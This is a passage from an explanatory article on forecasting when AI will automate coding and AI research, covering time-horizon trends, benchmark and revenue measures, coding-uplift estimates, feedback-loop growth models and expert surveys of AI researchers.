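| Ten working years | 9.0 | Early 2032 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2028 |
| 100 working years | 12.3 | Early 2034 | Mid-2030 | Early 2029 |
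| Longer than any finite horizon | Infinite | Never | Never | Late 2029 |

Whether the trend accelerates hardly affects the forecast date for a threshold of one month, but changes it by 18 months for a threshold of 100 years. A forecaster who thinks no finite horizon would be enough gets a date only from the accelerating curve. That curve reaches infinity because its doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months.

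The two curves look alike for a long time. After four doublings, the accelerating one is only two months ahead, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty interval for a single model. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which showed about four hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours the following April, so discarding the curve because of one model would have been a mistake.

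### From coding tasks to real work

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the time horizon soon after it appeared. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they praise the care that went into the tasks but call the vertical axis arbitrary, because the time a task takes depends on many things besides its difficulty for a computer. They argue that one could choose word-counting and question-answering tasks that put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 30 seconds, or choose others that put it at 20 minutes.

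The level does depend on the choice of tasks, but the growth rate seems to depend on it less. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though the data were weaker than for software. If only the level is wrong, the effect on a forecast is limited. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by 12 months at the recent rate or 23 months at the older one.

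Critics also think that succeeding half the time is too low a standard. METR answers that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, so a stricter standard delays the date without changing the slope. On GPT-5's curve, raising the standard from 50% to 80% adds 2.5 doublings, or nine months at the recent rate. Raising it from 50% to 99% would add about eight doublings, because the same curve implies a 99% horizon of only half a minute. METR doesn't report that level, since measuring it would require many more very short tasks. The reliability needed depends on the work. A 50% success rate may be quite useful to a programmer who can quickly test the result and discard failures, but it would be useless for moving a ship.

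A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites METR's "messiness" score, which runs from 0 to 16. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom punish mistakes, and rest on a small and biased sample of human workers. METR acknowledges most of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

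In late 2026, forecasters could check the benchmark against work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes. Extrapolating METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

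The gap matters most if it is growing, because the benchmark's slope would then be misleading too. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than on the benchmark, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the figures understate progress. Even so, a forecaster whose event involves unsupervised research should probably assume a later date than the benchmark alone implies.

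Nobody knows what horizon would correspond to AGI, or even to an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project lists this as a major weakness of its own method, and is unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second Thoughts argues that the trend is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive but is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. This seems sensible, because the ability to complete long, well-specified tasks is probably necessary for automating research even if it isn't sufficient, so the trend can suggest an earliest date. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about three working months by the end of 2027. Anyone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 must therefore think either that a three-month horizon is enough or that the trend will accelerate.

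### Benchmark scores and company revenue

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader than the time horizon. It combines 37 benchmarks into one score, so it is less distorted when one of them becomes too easy. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also leads in mathematics, with 170, but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A forecaster interested in automated coding might reasonably prefer the software score.

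Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Under that rule, the two rates imply a doubling every 4.3 or 3.7 months, close to METR's direct estimate. This is only a partial check, since the index and the time horizon both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

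A point on the index has no meaning outside it, so choosing a threshold is even harder than for the time horizon. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

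Company revenue avoids some of these problems, because customers pay for results rather than test scores. Todd calls it the hardest measure to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

This looks like an acceleration, but it may come from adding two steady trends. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Combined growth then approaches tenfold a year if the faster-growing company can keep up its pace. Todd says the crucial question is whether Anthropic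 can, and leaves it open.

The AI Futures Project estimates a date from revenue by relating revenue to capability. It found that the leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and guessed how much such a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. If that were 20 times today's revenue (an invented figure), the company would reach it in 20 months if revenue grew sixfold a year, or 16 months if it grew tenfold. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company uses for customers instead of research. A company that kept its best system for its own use could have an Automated Coder without a matching rise in revenue.

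### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The AI Futures Project now gives it more weight than time horizons or revenue because uplift is closer to the event the group wants to forecast. The group also finds it easier to estimate an Automated Coder's uplift than its time horizon.

Engineers who get no help from AI have an uplift of 1, so the quantity to extrapolate is the gain, uplift − 1. If the uplift is u₀ today and the target is u*, the wait is

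T = d × log₂[(u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)],

where d is now the doubling time of the gain.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must rise from 1 to 19, and this takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, the Automated Coder would arrive in 21 months, in spring 2028. Like the group's other forecasts, this assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

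The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, or a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's longer trend, and then to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The project's full model, which also includes AI's effect on research, has a median target of 32x. The table shows the effect of varying each input.

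| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Target | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 32x | 17 months | January 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
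| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

Raising the target from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast. The estimate of current uplift affects the date far more, because the gain is still small and a modest disagreement about it amounts to several doublings of the gain. Using 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, would add almost two years.

The evidence is also weakest for the current uplift, because most of it comes from asking people how much faster they work. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial felt faster with AI but took 19% longer. Their uplift was about 0.84x, which is a negative gain, and the formula gives no result for negative gains. A later METR study measured an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

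Staff surveys at AI companies give much higher numbers. Anthropic's researchers reported an average of 4x with Mythos Preview, but Todd cites an estimate of 1.6x by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The survey was informal, and the heaviest users of AI were probably the most likely to answer. Kokotajlo accepts that employees exaggerate, but argues that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing. That is a fair point about the growth rate, but exaggeration still inflates the starting point. Starting from a gain of 0.6 (1.6x) instead of 3 (4x) delays arrival by 2.3 doublings, or nearly a year.

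Asking people what they would give up for AI tools may measure uplift better than asking how much faster they feel. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies an uplift of about 1.7x, close to Greenblatt's figure. The answer is still an opinion, since nobody had to make the trade.

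Research needs computing power as well as labor, so even an accurate figure for how much faster individuals work would not show how much faster a company makes progress. In October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which was studying the company at the time, called these answers very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that progress on the company's own capability index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

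Kokotajlo noticed that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave roughly the same date for the Automated Coder, and became somewhat more confident as a result. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three and the group's model converts each to a date using the same projection of effective compute. If that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early.

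## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, and a forecaster who extends the trend in past progress assumes that research effort will keep growing as it did then. If AI systems take over part of the work, effort may grow faster, and each improvement may help produce the next. Progress could also slow, because companies can't keep multiplying their computing power and staff indefinitely. Some forecasters therefore model the research process itself.

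METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast is some evidence that AI is already speeding up research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. But the 1.9 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

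### When the loop speeds up

Let S be software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of each unit of compute. Most models of AI research borrow an equation from growth economics:

(1/S) dS/dt = R / S^β.

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, S. R is the research input, and β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easier ones. If β is 0.6, doubling S cuts the growth rate by about a third for the same research input.

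Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research input. Suppose that, with staff and computing power held fixed, R is proportional to S^m. Then

(1/S) dS/dt = kS^(m − β),

where k is a constant. If m is greater than β, growth speeds up, because AI's contribution rises faster than the problems get harder. If m is less than β, diminishing returns win and growth slows. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before it. With β at 0.6, an m of 0.3 makes each doubling 23% longer than the last. An m of 0.9 makes each one 19% shorter, and S would become infinite in about five times the length of the first doubling if software had no physical limits.

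Even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause explosive growth, it can bring the arrival of transformative AI forward. If growth in staff and computing power raises R at a rate of a per year, software efficiency eventually grows at a/β without AI's help and at a/(β − m) with it. When β is 0.6 and m is 0.3, AI's help doubles the long-run growth rate.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, applies the loop with only eight parameters:

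dS/dt = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining task, and when it can do 99%, a hundred times as many are available. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and approaches 100% without reaching it.

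Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, but growth never explodes in this model because m is below β once AI does most of the work. At that point, m equals α times the parameter that sets how quickly automation follows capability. Under Kwa's ranges, that product is at most about 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. The date is early because computing power and staff keep growing, and automation multiplies the effect of the staff. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to take over nearly all AI research by the early 2030s without predicting an intelligence explosion.

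### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a much more detailed model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The original has 33 parameters. It mainly projects how AI's ability to automate and speed up research on AI software changes over time, and it divides this path into three stages.

| Stage | Main inputs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Trend in coding ability, growth in compute and staff, speedup from AI so far | Automated Coder |
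| Automating research taste | Benefit of nearly unlimited coding, AI's taste at the start, how fast its taste improves | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| After full automation | Further gains in taste, growth in compute, how fast new ideas become harder to find | Superintelligence, and eventually the limits of intelligence |

In the original version, the coding stage starts with the authors' estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which it converts into effective compute. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. Unlike Kwa's curve, this one would level off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a finite level of capability, where AI can do all coding tasks.

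The model then combines coding labor with the computing power available for experiments to get experiment throughput, roughly how much experimentation the company can carry out. In this step, a hundred times as much coding labor counts as only ten times as much, because each extra coder working in parallel adds less than the last. Multiplying throughput by research taste gives R, the research input in the loop.

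In December the authors assumed that a top researcher's taste yields 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher's. In their model, AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing its weakest researchers, and much faster once AI's taste is better than nearly everyone's.

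After full automation, the outcome depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, which is the condition m > β again. With Lifland's parameters, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Some takeoffs lasted a few months, while others began as an explosion but stalled until the company had more compute.

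To turn the model into a forecast, the modellers give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for each parameter, runs the equations forward and records when each milestone arrives. It repeats this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs had an Automated Coder by the end of 2029, the model's probability of reaching that milestone by then would be 30%. Some draws are correlated, because the modellers assume that AI whose coding improves quickly will probably improve quickly in research taste too.

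The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some parameter values have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the spread of dates can look more objective than it is. More runs smooth the curve, but they can't correct a wrong guess or account for an obstacle the model leaves out.

In August the authors began running the model separately with time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, then combining the results using personal weights. They also corrected the assumption that today's progress was only as fast as people would have managed without AI, which would have made the Automated Coder seem closer than it was as AI's contribution grew. Another change slowed the takeoff by accounting for the need to train a model again before using most new algorithms. The earlier version had assumed that AI benefited from them immediately.

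### Why the new model gave later dates than *AI 2027*

The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used a simpler model of the same loop. It predicted a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Such a system would be as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

With Lifland's median parameters, the older model put this milestone in January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially, or September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

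| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments as well as labor | 1 year |

The two-year change had two causes. The older model overestimated how much AI systems midway between those of 2025 and the superhuman coder would speed up research, partly because of a bug. It also left out diminishing returns, in effect setting β to zero. If AI permanently doubled the research input, the older model would halve the remaining wait, so five years of progress would take two and a half. With β at 0.6, the same doubling eventually makes software only about 3.2 times as efficient as it would otherwise be, which saves about nine months if software efficiency grows fivefold a year.

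These corrections changed the model's forecast more than the new evidence of 2025 did. The authors' personal forecasts moved less than the model's, because Lifland had never fully trusted the older version. That version's median was December 2028, while Lifland's own was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* adds that several newspapers made the shift look larger by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one.

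The blogger titotal had published a detailed criticism of the older model in 2025, arguing that it had very little empirical validation and that no data supported its superexponential curve. A modeller who sets several parameters by hand can draw many different curves through the same few points. titotal also objected that the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems, but had used their own judgment to decide when AI would reach the top score.

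The authors agreed that more validation would be better, but said it wasn't feasible for a model that included every important factor. They defended adjusting estimates by judgment and argued that publishing an imperfect model shows the reasoning behind a forecast better than giving a date with a vague explanation.

Readers found a more specific problem with the superexponential curve. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one hour or one second. The curve therefore gives an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today. One of the authors conceded that the curve was crude and that its parameters made sense only for the current horizon. The author said they would have thought strong acceleration much less likely if time horizons had still been very short.

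As with Cotra's report, readers could find the problem because the authors had published their assumptions. But the older model's exact dates deserved little weight. Its authors later had to move them by years without a comparable change in the evidence.

### Models that include hardware and the economy

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, whose 2040 date Crox later updated, calculates future computing power, whereas the AI Futures Model takes it as an input. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three linked equations, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each equation combines capital, labor and effective compute, and AI can take over tasks in all three areas. Cheaper chips and a richer economy then provide more compute for the next period.

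Davidson measures how gradually AI takes over tasks by the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do all of them. A wide gap gives partial automation more time to speed up research before full automation, but it also puts full automation further away.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, extends the loop to saving and investment. *Announcing GATE* describes how automation raises economic growth and part of the extra output pays for more AI development. Investors in the model also decide how to divide their money between chips, research and other capital. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive, since companies can't build factories and data centers instantly.

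Both models base the compute requirement on the human brain, as Cotra did, instead of on measured coding ability. With its median parameters, GATE gives 2034 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE is better suited to questions about when AI will transform the economy, but its compute requirement is less closely tied to what current systems can do. Neither Davidson's report nor the GATE paper claims that its model describes the period after full research automation well.

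### Which assumptions move the date most

In the original AI Futures Model, the most important assumption is whether time-horizon doublings get easier. METR's note reports that changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other settings, switching to a pure exponential delayed it by only five years, to 2034, and using the faster recent trend of about four months per doubling brought it back to 2030. The two forecasters' thresholds probably explain much of the difference. Lifland thought an Automated Coder might need a horizon of 125 years, which an exponential trend takes a long time to reach.

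Kokotajlo defends the accelerating curve with a simple picture. An AI does more than a person in the first few minutes of a task but makes less progress with each additional hour, so the person eventually overtakes it. If a₀ and h₀ are the early results of the AI and the person, and a and h are their hourly progress, the person catches up after

(a₀ − h₀)/(h − a)

hours. As a approaches h, this time horizon goes to infinity. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post replied that nobody works on a task for centuries, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo accepted that an exponential trend with a lower threshold was also reasonable. For the date, the choice of threshold and the shape of the curve have to go together. Combining an exponential with a 125-year requirement gives a very late forecast that neither side of this exchange was defending.

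Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons, and its dates vary less. Even with strong diminishing returns (β = 0.9), the median is 2034. Slow automation delays the date past 2036 only if raising the automated share from 50% to 73% requires software to become more than 37 times as efficient. The relative importance of labor and compute hardly affects the date, because both are growing quickly.

A rough check supports a date in the early 2030s. Suppose AI could do 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, when the uplift would be 1.6x. The odds of a task being automatable then rose from 1:4 to 3:5, or 2.4-fold. If they keep rising at that rate, the share reaches 99% in late 2031. But both starting figures are guesses, and Kwa set the other parameters in about 15 hours. One reader thought the model gave far too high a probability of 99% automation before 2040.

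### Bottlenecks in compute, experiments and data

Several researchers think these models exaggerate how much automated researchers can accomplish without more of the other inputs to research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, among others, for the argument that a shortage of compute could hold back the acceleration. Automated researchers may produce thousands of ideas, but if testing them requires large training runs, most of the ideas will have to wait for compute.

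The strength of this argument depends on how well labor can replace compute. The AI Futures Model uses the equation

X = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where X is experiment throughput, C is now experiment compute and L is coding labor, both after diminishing returns and scaled to 1 today. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is negative, labor and compute need each other, and even infinite labor can't raise X above w^(1/ρ).

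| ρ, with w set at 0.5 for illustration | Greatest possible speedup from coding labor |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.5 | 4x |
| −0.155 (the authors' median) | 87x |
| 0 | No limit |

A small disagreement about ρ can therefore lead one person to expect an intelligence explosion and another to expect a modest acceleration. The authors' 90% range for the effect of unlimited coding labor ran from 2x to 201x. There is little direct evidence about research with vastly more labor than compute, because no company has ever worked under those conditions.

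Defenders of fast timelines reply that researchers with abundant labor would choose projects that need less compute, and that better taste would let them learn more from each experiment. Kwa adds that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters, so extreme cases have little effect on the date. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* used surveys of AI researchers and other estimates to allow for compute bottlenecks, and still estimated that full automation of AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

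The evidence from Anthropic is consistent with a bottleneck that slows the loop without stopping it. Even if some employees are 12 times as productive, as they reported, Kwa's equation implies that software progress speeds up by only 1.3 to 2.4 times, a range that includes METR's figure of 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. That finding applies to the next year or so, and the shortages that Erdil and others have in mind might appear later.

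Data could be another limit. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and Lifland thinks modelling data realistically would probably move the forecast later. AI also needs far more examples than people do, and it doesn't learn continuously from its work. Kokotajlo considers these related weaknesses plausible obstacles to AGI, but he doubts that companies must solve either one before automating AI research, since a company could collect experience from all its deployed agents and retrain its models regularly.

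Other obstacles are harder to model mathematically. FutureSearch, which co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected, partly because companies might put commercial success ahead of the race to AGI. Halstead worries that AI's judgment and trustworthiness will improve more slowly than its technical skill. If people still have to check AI's work, uplift could level off even as models become better programmers.

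The arrival of transformative AI also depends on the rest of the economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, separate intelligence from physical production and point out that machines, buildings and human labor don't grow as fast as software. That could delay rapid economic growth, but it matters much less for AI research, which takes place mostly on computers.

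### Adjusting the result for unknown errors

A model can't include an obstacle that nobody has thought of, so modellers usually adjust its output before giving their own forecasts. In December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, citing data and unknown mistakes. Lifland's earlier decision to distrust the *AI 2027* model had turned out well. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions.

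Halstead's August figures show the same adjustment in terms of probability. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead considered this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. One way to get there, though Halstead did not describe it this way, is to give the model 80% of the weight and a more cautious view the other 20%:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

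Under the cautious view, the chance would be 20% by 2030 and about 40% by 2035. Writing the adjustment this way makes it easier to criticise, because readers can judge whether a one-in-five chance that the model is badly wrong is reasonable. That one-in-five figure may even be too low, given the size of the corrections in 2025.

Unknown errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips, which could speed up progress, and Lifland and Halstead both shortened their takeoff forecasts to allow for it. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that hidden delays would make the step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI take at least six months. When the authors ran the model again in November 2026, after METR's report, their dates moved earlier. A forecaster who has no evidence about which way the missing factors would shift the date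 should widen the distribution on both sides instead of only moving the median later.

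## Using surveys and expert panels

Lifland and Halstead changed their model's dates to allow for unknown errors, and other people might have adjusted the same output differently. A survey collects the judgment of hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom have no model of their own to defend. AI Impacts has conducted its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the series as the longest-running. News reports usually quote one date from the survey, which is calculated by combining everyone's answers.

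### From individual answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a cumulative distribution. For HLMI, half of the respondents are given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half are given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimate the probability that HLMI will exist by the end of each. The researchers then fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points. They average the curves' probabilities for each year, and the published median is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

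Averaging respondents' answers in years would give absurd results. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers.

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found that the curve-fitting was often poor. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. The original method allowed such errors because it penalised a gap of a few percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%, although near 99% the same gap means a much larger change in the odds. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched all three points exactly, the combined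 forecast hardly changed.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Suppose three people give probabilities of 0%, 10% and 80% for 2040, and 20%, 95% and 100% for 2100. The mean is 30% for 2040 and 72% for 2100, while the median is 10% and 95%. The median therefore rises later and then more steeply, which makes the group look more certain about the date. The table shows Adamczewski's results with both methods.

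| Answers included | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published median for full automation of labor was 2116, slightly later than in this recalculation.)

The average forecast reaches an 80% chance of full automation of labor in 2843, but probably few respondents believed in that date. Opinion was polarised, with one large group giving full automation almost no chance by 2100 and another treating it as nearly certain. If more than a fifth of the individual probability curves stay close to zero for centuries, the average can't reach 80% until some of them rise.

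Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. Another common method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. It combines 1% and 10% into 3.2%, but 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while the ordinary mean is between 5% and 6% in both cases. The geometric mean of odds fails on this survey because so many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result zero.

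The mean seems safer for someone planning around an early arrival, since it reflects the answers of the minority who expect HLMI soon. The spread of answers is also worth checking. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, so no average of their answers represents a consensus.

### Four surveys, 2016 to 2024

The medians below use the mean of probabilities. The last column counts the years from the survey to the HLMI date.

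| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Years until HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 |

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and used nearly identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Another group surveyed researchers in 2019 but changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so its dates don't belong in the same series. In 2023 AI Impacts extended the survey to six conferences and journals. It compared about a thousand people offered $50 with a thousand offered nothing, then decided to pay everyone. About 15% of those it reached responded.

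AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026, a Hungarian news report).

In the six years to 2022, the HLMI date moved by only about a year. Over about the next 14 months, it shifted earlier by 13 years, and the date for full automation of labor by 48 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those months and are the obvious explanation, but the survey can't separate their effect from the effect of surveying a wider sample. The shift between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because both surveys drew on the same six venues.

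Researchers changed their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive much more than their views about what would follow it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty. The medians in the 2023 results were the same. In both surveys, 29% of respondents put the probability that the argument for an intelligence explosion was right above 60%. The move toward earlier dates therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more convinced by the feedback models in the previous section.

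### How the wording changes the answer

The two ways of asking for a date give very different results. In 2023, the median respondent who was given probabilities and asked for the number of years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, in 2043. The median respondent who was given periods and asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, in 2063. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the 20-year gap comes from the wording.

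The same thing happens with much narrower questions. Adamczewski looked at the answers on automating the work of a retail salesperson. The median answer among people shown time periods was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those shown probabilities, about 85% gave an earlier date for a 50% chance.

Forecasters can test whether the way a question is asked affects their own answers by writing down the year by which they think the event is 50% likely, waiting a day, and then estimating the probability that it happens by that year. If the second answer is 30%, they don't yet have a settled forecast. The published HLMI median of 2047 combines both versions of the question, so it lies between two groups' answers, which would probably have been similar if both groups had seen the same version.

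The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was 69 years in 2023 and still 56 years in 2024. The authors say it is unclear why it is so large. The questions differ in more than their definitions. Respondents asked about full automation of labor first consider several particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may remind them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Also, only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

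Readers rarely learn about the later date, the one for full automation of labor. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts finds new respondents for each survey, so changes in its results can come from changes in the sample. The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and should run until 2028. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, and it asks participants to explain their forecasts.

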